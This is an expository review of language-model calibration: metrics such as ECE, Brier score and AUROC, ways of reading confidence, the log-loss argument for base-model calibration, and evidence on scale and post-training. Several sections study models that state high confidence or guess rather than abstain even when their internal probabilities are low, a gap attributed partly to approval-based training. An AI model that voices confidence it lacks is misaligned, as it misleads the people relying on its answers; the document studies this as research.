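# Internal calibration and expressed confidence in language models as they scale

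## Calibration, confidence and the claim to be tested

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. These probabilities are one measure of the model's confidence in an answer. Another is the answer's wording, which may include "I am 95% sure" or "possibly", or no qualification at all. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. If a model is calibrated, 80% of the answers to which it gives 80% confidence are right. Work on both measures has led to the claim that models increasingly "know" when they are wrong, while their answers sound as sure as before.

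A model's expressed confidence can differ from its internal probability. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The birthday is in autumn. Someone who asked only once would have seen a date with nothing to distinguish it from a correct answer. Yet the model almost certainly gave that date a low probability, because if it had put 0.9 on any single date, three independent attempts would produce three different dates less than 3% of the time.

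### From base model to assistant

Pretraining adjusts a model, at each position in a very large body of text, to raise the probability it gives to the token that came next. In *Express Your Doubts*, Wagner and Abend (2026) classify this as distribution estimation, where the ideal result gives every continuation the probability with which it occurs in that kind of text. A model with only this training is called a pretrained or base model.

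Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers usually begin with instruction tuning, which continues the same kind of training on examples of requests with good responses. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, each answer gets a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. When a program can check the result, as in much of mathematics, the score comes from that check.

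Most requests have no such check, so developers rely on people's judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, developers train a reward model to predict those preferences, and the reward model scores answers during reinforcement learning. Approval-based training is the broader term for any training that rewards answers that a person, or a model imitating a person's judgement, rates highly.

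Wagner and Abend use a biased coin to explain why training with rewards changes what a token probability means. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, a good estimate gives heads a probability of 0.6. But a model that earns a reward for each correct guess does best by guessing heads every time, which puts its probability for the word "heads" at 1. Nothing in the reward itself favours 0.6, though developers usually limit this shift by adding a penalty for drifting from the pretrained distribution.

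### The measures

The standard definition of calibration comes from Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. Write $\hat{Y}$ for the model's answer, $Y$ for the right answer and $\hat{P}$ for the confidence. Calibration is perfect when

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1.}$$

Calibration is defined over a set of answers, so a single answer can't be well or badly calibrated. The same model may be calibrated on trivia but not on arithmetic. A model is overconfident when its confidence is higher than its accuracy, and underconfident when it is lower.

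A reliability diagram makes this visible. It sorts answers into bins by confidence and plots each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal and an overconfident model's points fall below it. The diagram leaves out how many answers each bin holds, so an alarming point may rest on a handful of them. Expected calibration error (ECE) puts the counts back in and reduces the picture to one number:

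$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\bigr|$$

Here $N$ is the total number of answers, $n_m$ is the number in bin $m$, $\text{acc}_m$ is the fraction of answers in that bin that are correct, and $\text{conf}_m$ is the average confidence across all answers in that bin.

The Brier score needs no bins. With $p_i$ for the confidence in answer $i$, and $y_i$ equal to 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong,

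$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2.$$

A lower Brier score is better, and a confident error raises the score far more than a hesitant one. It is also a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the real probability.

Discrimination is a separate property: how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its average level. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, explain it as a bet. Draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random and bet that the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often the bet wins, with a tie counting as half a win:

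$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{right}} > s_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_{\text{right}} = s_{\text{wrong}})$$

A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 means that every right answer outranks every wrong one.

Ten answers are enough to work through all three by hand. Suppose a model gives five answers at 0.9 confidence and gets four right, then gives five at 0.6 and gets two right.

- For ECE, the upper bin has accuracy 0.8 against confidence 0.9, a gap of 0.1, and the lower bin has 0.4 against 0.6, a gap of 0.2. Each bin holds half the answers, so ECE is 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15.
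- For the Brier score, the four right answers at 0.9 cost 0.01 each and the wrong one costs 0.81. The two right answers at 0.6 cost 0.16 each and the three wrong ones 0.36 each. The total is 2.25, and dividing by ten gives 0.225.
- For AUROC, six right answers and four wrong ones make 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs, the two tie in 10, and the wrong answer is ahead in 2. That makes (12 + 5)/24 = 17/24, about 0.71.

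Now keep the same ten answers, six right and four wrong, and change only the confidence attached to them.

| Confidence in the first five | Confidence in the other five | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| 0.80 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.71 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.37 | 0.369 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.363 | 0.50 |

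Giving every answer a confidence of 0.60 is perfectly calibrated when 60% of them are correct, but it doesn't help distinguish good answers from bad ones. Replacing confidences of 0.80 and 0.40 with 0.99 and 0.95 makes them badly calibrated but leaves the ranking of the answers unchanged. A program that sorts answers by confidence could make full use of the difference between 99% and 95%, though a person would hardly notice it. If every answer gets 0.95, the scores don't help a person or a program decide which answers to doubt.

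ECE figures are safer to compare within one paper than across papers, because papers calculate ECE differently. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) warn in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that the value depends on the choice of bins. For example, if five answers at 0.7 confidence are all right and three of five at 0.9 are right, ECE is 0.3 when each confidence level has its own bin, but 0 when all ten answers share one bin, because the errors cancel. Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, use ten bins with equal numbers of answers, and for multiple-choice questions they count only the option to which the model gives the highest probability. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, count all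 four options.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also consider AUROC less useful than calibration once a model is in use, because it ignores the confidence values themselves. That seems right for someone who reads "90%" and has to decide whether to act, but AUROC is probably the more direct test of whether a model registers its own errors. A few hundred marked answers are enough to rescale confidence that is consistently too high, for example from 0.90 and 0.60 to 0.80 and 0.40, but no rescaling that keeps the order will improve a bad ranking.

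### Ways of reading confidence

All of these measures start from a confidence score. Researchers get that score in at least seven ways, and which one they choose matters as much as the measure itself.

The answer-token probability is the most direct. A model's probability for a whole answer $y$ to a question $x$ is the product of its probabilities for the tokens:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

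A model's confidence is simple to read from token probabilities when the answer is a single letter in a multiple-choice test. It is harder to read when the answer spans several tokens, because their probabilities can be combined in different ways. In a case from *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026), a patient reports stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever, and the model answers "appendicitis". The word takes three tokens, with probabilities 0.3204, 0.9722 and 0.9999. The paper uses their average, 0.76. Their product is 0.31, and the cube root of the product, which adjusts for length, is 0.68.

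Free-form answers add a further problem because the probability of a single answer is split among different wordings, such as "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris". To avoid this, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, have a model answer the same question many times, use a second model to reduce each response to a short answer, and group the responses that mean the same. The semantic confidence is the share of responses in the largest group. In the medical case, ten of the fifteen sampled answers were appendicitis, which gives a semantic confidence of 0.67.

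To measure P(True), Kadavath and colleagues show the model a question with the answer it proposed, ask whether the answer is true or false, and record the probability it gives to "true". For P(IK), short for "I know", they train an extra output on the model to predict, from the question alone, how likely the model is to answer correctly. They point out that this output might reflect how hard a question is for anyone, rather than what this particular model knows.

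A probe reads a model's activations, the internal numbers that the model computes on the way to its next token. The simplest probe is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, $w \cdot x + b$, and it leaves the model unchanged. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) have a model answer each question 50 times, record the fraction of right answers, and fit a linear regression that predicts this fraction from the activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about correctness and that someone with graded answers can extract it. It does not show that the model uses that information when it writes. The word "know", applied to a model, tends to confuse having the information with using it.

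The remaining measures of confidence come from the text the model writes. A stated number is the easiest to score. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) have the model answer first and then rate its confidence in that answer from 0 to 99. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues ask for a percentage, or for one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", which they convert to evenly spaced values between 0 and 1. In the medical case, the model put its confidence at 60.

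Unprompted hedges such as "I think" and "it is likely that" don't come with a number, so researchers have to assign one. Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, train a scoring model on people's ratings of how assertive a text sounds. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, instead take all the sentences in which a model writes a word such as "perhaps" and average its internal confidence in them, estimated from repeated samples. If a model wrote "perhaps" only where it was nearly certain, the word would mislead a human reader who took it in its usual sense, but it would still indicate the model's confidence to anyone who knew how the model used it.

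Whether a model declines to answer shows only whether its confidence fell below some threshold, which depends on what training rewarded. Kalai and colleagues compare the model's situation to an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, so a candidate trying to maximise their score never leaves a blank. A model that rarely declines may therefore still have low internal confidence in many of its answers.

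A chatbot user sees the last three of these readings: the stated number (if they ask for it), the hedges and the refusals. They can also approximate semantic confidence by asking the same question in several fresh conversations, though few people will. Some developers can get token probabilities, and therefore P(True). Together AI's developer documentation page *Log probabilities* explains how to request them. The leading commercial models are less consistent in providing them. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer quotes an error message that token log probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models". *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a post on Google's forum, reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash returned them and that newer models do not. Probes require access to the activations, which in practice is limited to the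 developer of a closed model or anyone who runs an open one.

Since these readings come from different computations, a model can be calibrated on one and not on another. Suppose that for the ten answers above, the token probabilities were 0.80 and 0.40 while the model wrote "95% sure" under every answer. Its internal confidence would have an ECE of 0 and its stated confidence an ECE of 0.35. On single answers, stated confidence can be too high or too low relative to internal confidence. *Confidence Under the Hood* (2024) gives examples from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. Asked what presents a danger when a gas spreads out of an open container, the model answered "fumes" with an internal confidence of 0.66 and a stated confidence of "very certain". Asked which body of water has the fewest plants and animals, it answered "glacier" with an internal confidence of 0.99 and a stated confidence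 of "not certain".

Stated confidence can therefore be judged against two standards. One is correctness, as in the definition from Guo and colleagues. The other is the model's internal confidence, and Liu and Cohan call agreement with it faithful calibration. If a model's internal confidence is 0.9 and it writes "almost certainly" but is wrong half the time, its stated confidence is faithful but miscalibrated. The error is in the internal confidence, so reporting that confidence more exactly would mislead people just as much.

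### Five propositions

Miao and Ungar argue for a strong form of the claim, in which a model's activations contain the information it needs to state its confidence accurately, but the process that generates the text fails to use it. With the parts about scale and approval included, the claim consists of five propositions, each of which could be false even if the others are true.

1. *Internal confidence tracks correctness.* An AUROC near 0.5 for the internal readings would count heavily against this. High ECE alone would count for less, because rescaling might remove it. There is also a subtler way to fail: if a reading predicted another model's errors as well as the model's own, it would be measuring the difficulty of the question, and "knows when it is wrong" would overstate the finding.

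2. *It does so better in larger models.* The fair test compares models of several sizes from one family, with the same training and the same questions. AUROC that stays flat or falls as size increases would be evidence against. One complication has no clean solution: larger models make fewer mistakes, so AUROC at two sizes involves two different sets of wrong answers, and the mistakes that remain may be harder to detect.

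3. *After post-training, stated confidence is high whether or not the answer is right.* This fails if models state clearly lower confidence in their wrong answers than in their right ones, or if their hedges and refusals fall mostly where they would have been wrong. A consistent but tiny difference, such as 99% against 95%, would leave it true for human readers and false for software.

4. *Scale does not change that.* What counts against it is a widening difference, as models grow, between the confidence they state in right answers and in wrong ones. Falling ECE is not enough. A model that writes "95%" under everything has an ECE of 0.35 when it is right 60% of the time and 0.05 when it is right 90% of the time, and the larger model's statements still give no hint about which answers to doubt.

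5. *Training on approval causes or preserves the difference between internal and stated confidence.* "Causes" and "preserves" need separate tests. If base models already state high confidence indiscriminately, or if models whose reinforcement learning relied only on automatic checks show the same difference, approval is at most a partial cause. It could still preserve a difference that began elsewhere, for instance in imitation of how people write. The evidence against that weaker version would be a difference that shrinks as approval-based training proceeds, or one that stays the same size after developers have corrected a reward model that favours confident answers.

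## How well pretrained models' probabilities track correctness

The idea that a base model's probabilities track correctness comes mostly from multiple-choice tests from 2022. Kadavath and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, tested four base models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). All four had trained on 850 billion tokens, so they differed mainly in size. The questions came from BIG Bench, a large collection of tasks from many contributors, MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, and three narrower sets: LogiQA (logic), QuALITY (reading) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions).

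Each prompt contained a question, a list of options labelled (A), (B), (C) and so on, and the word "Answer". The model's confidence in an option was the probability it assigned to that option's letter. A letter has no paraphrases, so the probability of an answer isn't split among different wordings. Calibration was worse in BIG Bench's default format, where the model writes out the option in full.

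When answer options were lettered, the largest models were well calibrated, even on LogiQA, which was difficult for them. Calibration improved with size in almost all cases, and it improved further when the prompt included a few solved questions from the same test. Accuracy also rose with size, but across BIG Bench, Kadavath and colleagues saw no noticeable correlation between a model's accuracy on a task and its calibration on that task.

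But when the researchers replaced the last option of each MMLU question with "none of the above", accuracy fell sharply and the probabilities for that option became badly calibrated. Even the 52B model chose it too rarely, and twenty solved examples in the prompt didn't help. A model can answer an ordinary multiple-choice question by comparing the options, but comparing them can't establish that they are all wrong, as "none of the above" requires.

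The 52B model's trouble was probably with the unusual option itself, since it could put a sensible probability on a single answer without comparing it to others. In another experiment, the researchers took the right answer to each BIG Bench question and one random wrong answer, showed them to the model separately, and asked whether each was true or false. The model was well calibrated here too, except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident.

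### Model size and length of training

In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) looked for the same trend in Pythia, a family of eight open models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Pythia suits this because every model trained on the same text in the same order, and its developers saved copies of each model throughout training. The effect of size depended on the task.

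- When the models predicted the next token at a random point in ordinary text, ECE was below 0.1 at every size, and the largest model was only slightly better than the smallest.
- When they predicted the first token of a name in a Wikipedia passage, a rough test of factual memory, both accuracy and calibration improved clearly with size.
- On MMLU, accuracy was barely above chance at every size, yet ECE fell with each step up.

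The MMLU result is not very impressive, because a model can be perfectly calibrated on MMLU without knowing any of the answers. Each question has four options, so the model only has to give each one 25%. The larger Pythia models had lower confidence, spread over a narrower range, which brought them closer to doing this. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the larger models are more aware of what they can't do. But the smaller models may just have strongly favoured some letters for no good reason, and the larger ones less so. Either way, accuracy was near chance, so the models had little correct knowledge for their confidence to track.

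Longer training had a similar effect. Zhu and colleagues followed the 1.4-billion-parameter model from training step 256 to 143,000. On ordinary text, ECE dropped early and then stayed low while accuracy kept rising, so a model can be well calibrated long before it is accurate. On names, the checkpoints from before step 1,000 were almost always wrong, whatever their confidence. On MMLU, calibration improved through most of training with hardly any gain in accuracy, but ECE rose at the last checkpoint. This may be a sign of overfitting, but confirming it would require later checkpoints.

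The trend with size also appeared in the LLaMA-2, OPT and instruction-tuned FLAN-T5 families. The original LLaMA models did not always follow it.

### Why predicting text should produce calibration

Pretraining minimises log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text that actually came next. Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple argue that calibration is a by-product of this training, because if a model were miscalibrated in a simple way, a simple adjustment would lower its loss, and training would already have made that adjustment.

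Suppose that on some set of questions a model has a semantic confidence of 70%, meaning that 70% of its responses give the same answer in one wording or another, but that this answer is right only 60% of the time. Counting just two outcomes, right and wrong, the average log loss is

$$-0.6\ln 0.7 - 0.4\ln 0.3 \approx 0.696.$$

If the model lowered its confidence to 60%, the loss would be

$$-0.6\ln 0.6 - 0.4\ln 0.4 \approx 0.673,$$

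and no other confidence would bring it lower. The model needs no new facts to make this gain. It has to multiply the probability of every wording of its favourite answer by about 0.643 and then rescale everything to sum to 1. The favourite answer's share goes from 0.70 to 0.45, and 0.45/(0.45 + 0.30) is 0.6. The wordings keep their probabilities relative to one another, and so do the rival answers, which means the saving of about 0.023 is the same however many of them there are.

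Kalai and colleagues have a shorter argument that doesn't involve questions and answers at all. Take the set $A$ of all texts to which the model $\hat{p}$ gives a probability above some threshold, and multiply those probabilities by a factor $s$, again rescaling to sum to 1. The slope of the loss at $s = 1$ has the same size as the gap between how often the model produces texts in $A$ and how often they occur in the training distribution $p$:

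$$\delta = \bigl|\hat{p}(A) - p(A)\bigr| = \left|\frac{d}{ds}\,\mathcal{L}(\hat{p}_s)\right|_{s=1}$$

If the slope isn't zero, some rescaling would reduce the loss, so training should push $\delta$ towards zero. A $\delta$ near zero is a weaker property than a low ECE because it concerns only a single threshold.

Kalai and colleagues prove that a model calibrated in this sense must make some mistakes. Their example is birthdays, which follow no pattern that a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, they expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The share of facts that appear once in a sample is a standard estimate of the share missing from it, and for a missing birthday the best a model can do is spread its probability over the calendar. Any date it then produces is almost certainly wrong, but the model is still calibrated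 because it gave that date a low probability. A model that always replied "I don't know" would avoid these errors, but it would predict text poorly and have a large $\delta$.

### What is proved and what is conjectured

The argument from Nakkiran and colleagues has three steps, and they fully prove only one. It is an exact statement of the 70% example. Let $p_x(z)$ be the probability that the model gives response $z$ to question $x$, and let $B(z)$ be the group of same-meaning responses to which $z$ belongs. The semantic confidence $c(x)$ is the total probability of the largest group, $k^*$:

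$$c(x) = \sum_{z:\,B(z)=k^*} p_x(z)$$

With $y$ for the reference answer, the model is semantically calibrated if, among questions with the same confidence, the largest group is right exactly that often:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathbf{1}\{B(y)=k^*\} - c(x) \,\big|\, c(x)\bigr] = 0$$

Now consider every adjustment of the kind used above. A function $\tau$ assigns to each level of confidence a number between −1 and 1, and the adjusted model $p_x^{\tau}$ multiplies the probability of each response in the largest group by $e^{\tau(c(x))}$ before rescaling. In the example, $\tau(0.7) = \ln 0.643 \approx -0.44$. The theorem is that the model is semantically calibrated if and only if

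$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log p_x(y)\bigr] \le \mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log p_x^{\tau}(y)\bigr] \quad \text{for every } \tau.$$

In words, a model is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions exactly when its loss on them can't fall through raising or lowering its confidence according to the confidence alone. The proof looks at what happens to the loss when one begins to apply an adjustment. It changes at the rate

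$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\tau(c(x))\,\bigl(c(x) - \mathbf{1}\{B(y)=k^*\}\bigr)\bigr],$$

and this is zero for every choice of $\tau$ only if confidence equals accuracy at every level. Because the loss is convex in these adjustments, a point where it is flat is also a minimum. The same equivalence holds approximately, so a model that is close to this minimum is close to calibrated.

None of this shows that a real model is anywhere near the minimum. To argue that it is, Nakkiran and colleagues assume that pretraining achieves any improvement available through an adjustment that is easy for the model to learn. There is a proof of a weaker claim, about networks slightly larger than those needed to represent the adjustment. The assumption seems reasonable to me partly because of that proof and partly because it is modest, since a model can satisfy it and still be far from the best possible.

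The remaining step is to say when the adjustment is easy to learn. A model writes one token at a time, so it can't lower the probability of "Paris" as a meaning. It has to start by changing the probability of its first token, before it has settled on any wording. The right change depends on $g$, the chance that a response beginning with that token will end up in the largest group. The token's new probability is proportional to its old one times

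$$1 + (e^{\tau} - 1)\,g.$$

In the 70% example, the adjustment multiplies the probability of a first token that always leads to the favourite answer by 0.86, and that of a first token that never leads there by 1.33. A token such as "The", which leaves the chance of the favourite answer at 70%, keeps its original probability. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit on top of the model can make these changes if the model already has the values of $g$ at each point in the response. The adjusted model would therefore be simple to build, but the proof doesn't show that training would produce it.

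To be calibrated, a model must be able to predict its own distribution of answers before it begins to write. For example, it must predict that about seven in ten of its responses will be some version of "Paris", but it doesn't have to identify which answer is right. The claim that base models meeting this condition will be calibrated on familiar kinds of question is a conjecture, supported mainly by experiments.

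### More than 650 evaluations

Nakkiran and colleagues tested base and post-trained models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, from families including Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama. They used four sets of open-ended questions: GSM8K (school mathematics), OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition mathematics), TriviaQA (trivia) and SimpleQA (facts chosen to be hard for earlier OpenAI models). Each prompt contained five solved examples, and each model answered every question 50 times. The examples led the model to reply in a word or phrase, in a full sentence or, for mathematics, with its reasoning written out before the answer (chain-of-thought). The combinations of model, question set and reply style came to more than 650 evaluations.

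| | Word or sentence | Chain-of-thought (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | Nearly all well calibrated | Underconfident |
| Post-trained models | Often overconfident | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2 |

Base models that answered directly were calibrated whether they replied in a word or a sentence. The theory implies this, because its condition concerns the meaning of the answer, not its phrasing.

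Chain-of-thought breaks the condition because, on a hard problem, a model can't predict its final answer until it has done the working. On GSM8K, this made base models unexpectedly underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but only a weak plurality of attempts reached it. For example, if 25 of 50 attempts reach the right answer, 72, and the other 25 give various wrong numbers, the semantic confidence is only 50%. The same base models were calibrated on the same questions when they answered immediately, so the mathematics itself isn't the cause.

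Nakkiran and colleagues tested the condition more directly by adding a small set of trainable weights to each of five Qwen2.5 base models. They trained these weights to predict the original model's answers from GSM8K questions alone. The original model tended to be well calibrated when the added weights learned to do this well. The result fits the theory, but it rests on fifteen data points from one model family and one dataset. Prediction and calibration were both poor only in the chain-of-thought runs and when the smallest model answered in sentences, so much of the correlation comes from the difference between reasoning and answering directly.

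The theory's argument for calibration also applies to instruction tuning on example responses, because this still minimises log loss. It doesn't apply to reinforcement learning or to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one with instruction tuning, and one with instruction tuning followed by DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. The comparison covers only one model lineage at one size, but unlike comparisons between unrelated models, it holds the starting model fixed.

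### Whether calibration improves with scale

Nakkiran and colleagues found no correlation between capability and calibration error among base models that answered directly. They used accuracy as a stand-in for scale because developers often don't publish how much data and computing they used to train a model. Even models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated. By contrast, larger models were generally better calibrated in the multiple-choice tests of Kadavath and colleagues and of Zhu and colleagues.

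Both findings can hold because a lettered question requires more steps than an open question with examples. The model has to assess the options, match the best one to its letter, and give that letter the right probability in a format that may be rare in its training text. A small model that can't yet do this may default to a simple pattern, such as favouring the first option. In an open question with examples, the model only has to predict its own answers, which small models can apparently already do.

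Several details suggest that size improves calibration until a model can handle the question format, and then makes little further difference. Solved examples, which make the format familiar, improved calibration in the multiple-choice tests, while an awkward option worsened it even at 52 billion parameters. The Pythia models were calibrated at every size on ordinary text, which they were trained to predict, but size mattered on MMLU. The smallest Qwen2.5 model, which was poorly calibrated when it answered GSM8K in sentences, was also poor at predicting its own answers in that style. A cleaner test would give one family of base models the same questions with and without lettered options.

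The analysis could also have missed a trend in open questions. Pooling model families with different training data could hide an improvement within each family, and estimates from 50 samples are noisy. When the true semantic confidence is 50%, the estimate for a single question is typically off by about seven percentage points.

Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2023) say their results in *A Close Look into the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models* partly contradict the view that larger models are better calibrated. They varied six factors, including model size, the amount of training data and whether a model had any pretraining. As training went on, the models' confidence kept rising in both right and wrong predictions, so the researchers concluded that the models do not learn to become calibrated.

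The conflict with the results on base models may come from differences in when training stops. Nakkiran and colleagues point out that people who train classifiers often continue after the loss on new data has begun to rise, because accuracy is still improving. People who pretrain language models watch that loss closely and stop before it rises. The log-loss argument for calibration applies only in the second case. If Chen and colleagues were tracking models as they were trained for particular tasks, as their list of factors suggests, their result is better evidence about that later training than about pretraining.

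The calibration evidence only weakly supports the claim that internal confidence tracks correctness better in larger models. Calibration clearly improves with scale in multiple-choice formats, but not in the broadest test of open questions. Flat calibration doesn't refute the claim, though, because discrimination can improve while calibration stays the same. In the earlier ten-answer example, confidences of 0.80 and 0.40 were no better calibrated than 0.60 for every answer, but only the varied confidences helped separate right answers from wrong ones.

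### Where calibration should fail

The argument from log loss is about how well a model's probabilities match what people write, and what people write isn't always true. If most text about a subject repeats a myth, a good predictor of text will give the myth a high probability. Kalai and colleagues list such copied errors among the causes of false statements in base models. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore expect their result not to extend to TruthfulQA, whose questions target common misconceptions.

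A model can be overconfident about misconceptions and still look calibrated overall. Suppose it answers 1,000 trivia questions with 80% confidence in each answer and gets 800 right, but only 10 of the 50 questions about popular myths. Its accuracy is 20% on the myths and 83% on the other 950 questions, yet its overall accuracy still matches its confidence. Nakkiran and colleagues explain that a model can be calibrated on both groups only if it can tell which group a question belongs to. This is difficult because a question about a myth usually looks like any other question.

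Kadavath and colleagues nevertheless found that their large models were well calibrated on TruthfulQA when the answer options were labeled with letters. Listing the true answer beside the common misconception may be enough to change the probabilities, since the model no longer has to produce the less common statement unaided. When the researchers included solved examples in a prompt, they took them from the test itself, which could reveal that the questions were tricks. Someone who simply asks a question based on a false belief provides neither answer options nor solved examples.

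Calibration is also likely to fail on unfamiliar data. In *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, Desai and Durrett (2020) tested two early pretrained models, BERT and RoBERTa, on paraphrase detection, commonsense reasoning and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Both were calibrated on data like their training data. On data from other sources, they were much better calibrated than an older kind of model without pretraining, which was overconfident. Pretraining seems to reduce the problem, but training the models to be less certain improved their calibration on unfamiliar data further.

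A model's own writing can become unfamiliar data too. During pretraining, every token the model predicts follows text from the corpus. When it generates a long passage, each token follows the model's earlier output, including any odd choices. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, measure the effect with a different notion of calibration, which needs no right answers. It compares a model's uncertainty over its own text with its log loss on human text:

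$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \hat{p}}\bigl[-\log \hat{p}(z)\bigr]}_{\text{entropy of its own text}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\bigl[-\log \hat{p}(y)\bigr]}_{\text{log loss on human text}}$$

If the entropy of a model's own text is higher than its log loss on human text, the model is less certain when it generates text than its success at predicting human text would justify. Cao and colleagues tested four families of base models, from about 0.4 billion to 72 billion parameters, on Wikipedia passages, stories and programming solutions. As a passage went on, log loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly, while the entropy of the models' own text kept rising. The researchers attribute this rise to a model sometimes generating a token that was rare in its training data, then having to continue from a context it can't handle well.

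Increasing model size barely reduces this error in prose. Cao and colleagues fit a power law, with error proportional to model size raised to an exponent. For Wikipedia and stories, the exponent was about 0 in the older model families and −0.13 in the newer ones. With an exponent of −0.10, a model ten times larger would still have 79% of the error. For code, the exponents were between −0.2 and −0.35, so a tenfold increase in size would remove roughly a third to a half of the error. Human prose has a longer tail of rare words than code, and larger training sets keep adding new ones. This might also contribute to the scattered answers that base models give after chain-of-thought, though neither group tested the connection.

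### Tests published in 2026

The 2026 tests of base models still use models released in 2024 and 2025. On MMLU, *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.036 for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, 0.061 for that of Qwen3 8B, and 0.135 for a third base model. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues test Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with up to 70 billion parameters. In both papers, calibration is worse after post-training.

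Only the developers of the leading closed models have access to the base versions, so public data on them is rare. A plot OpenAI published in 2023 shows that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning. If developers still pretrain on log loss and stop before the loss on new text rises, the theory implies that today's base models should also be calibrated when they answer familiar questions directly. The theory doesn't imply this for answers that follow a long chain of reasoning.

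## Whether a model can tell that its own answer is wrong

Even a well-calibrated model may be unable to pick out the particular answers that are wrong. Suppose a model completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" instead of "Honolulu". "The model knows it is wrong" could then mean three things:

- the model gave "Chicago" a low probability;
- the model judges "Chicago" false when someone shows it the answer and asks;
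- the model's activations contain information that predicts the error, whether or not its output reflects it.

The example comes from *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025), and it is a hard case because Obama and Chicago appear together so often in text. The researchers had two open models complete 12,293 factual sentences, then blocked each model's attention to the subject's name and measured how far its predictions shifted. They counted an error as driven by an association with the subject if the shift was larger than the average for correct answers. Of LLaMA-3-8B's 8,787 errors, 1,406 met this test. Most of the rest were closer to blind guesses, such as a birthplace for someone obscure.

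The table gives the AUROC with which several signals separated LLaMA-3-8B's errors from its correct answers.

| Signal | Guesses | Errors from association |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer token | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Probe on the subject's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

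On errors like "Chicago", token probability did no better than chance, and the best probe was mediocre. Cheang and colleagues conclude that activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, and that a model recalls a false association in much the same way as a fact. Some of this overlap comes from their sorting method, which selects errors that depend on the subject as heavily as correct answers do. Such errors still made up 14% of all completions about the best-known subjects, compared with 34% for other errors.

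Page views, in the last row of the table, were as good as the model's own probabilities at identifying guesses, even though they use no information from the model. This weakens the case for treating the other rows as evidence of self-knowledge.

### Asking the model: P(True)

Unlike Cheang and colleagues, Kadavath and colleagues asked models to judge their own answers, in classic experiments from 2022. They tested their base models on trivia, arithmetic, school mathematics, Python functions and LAMBADA, in which the model supplies a missing word in a passage. They first sampled an answer at temperature 1, drawing each token with the probability the model gave it. They then put the question and the answer into a new prompt with the options (A) True and (B) False, and recorded the model's probability for (A) as P(True). Nothing in the new prompt indicated that the model had written the answer.

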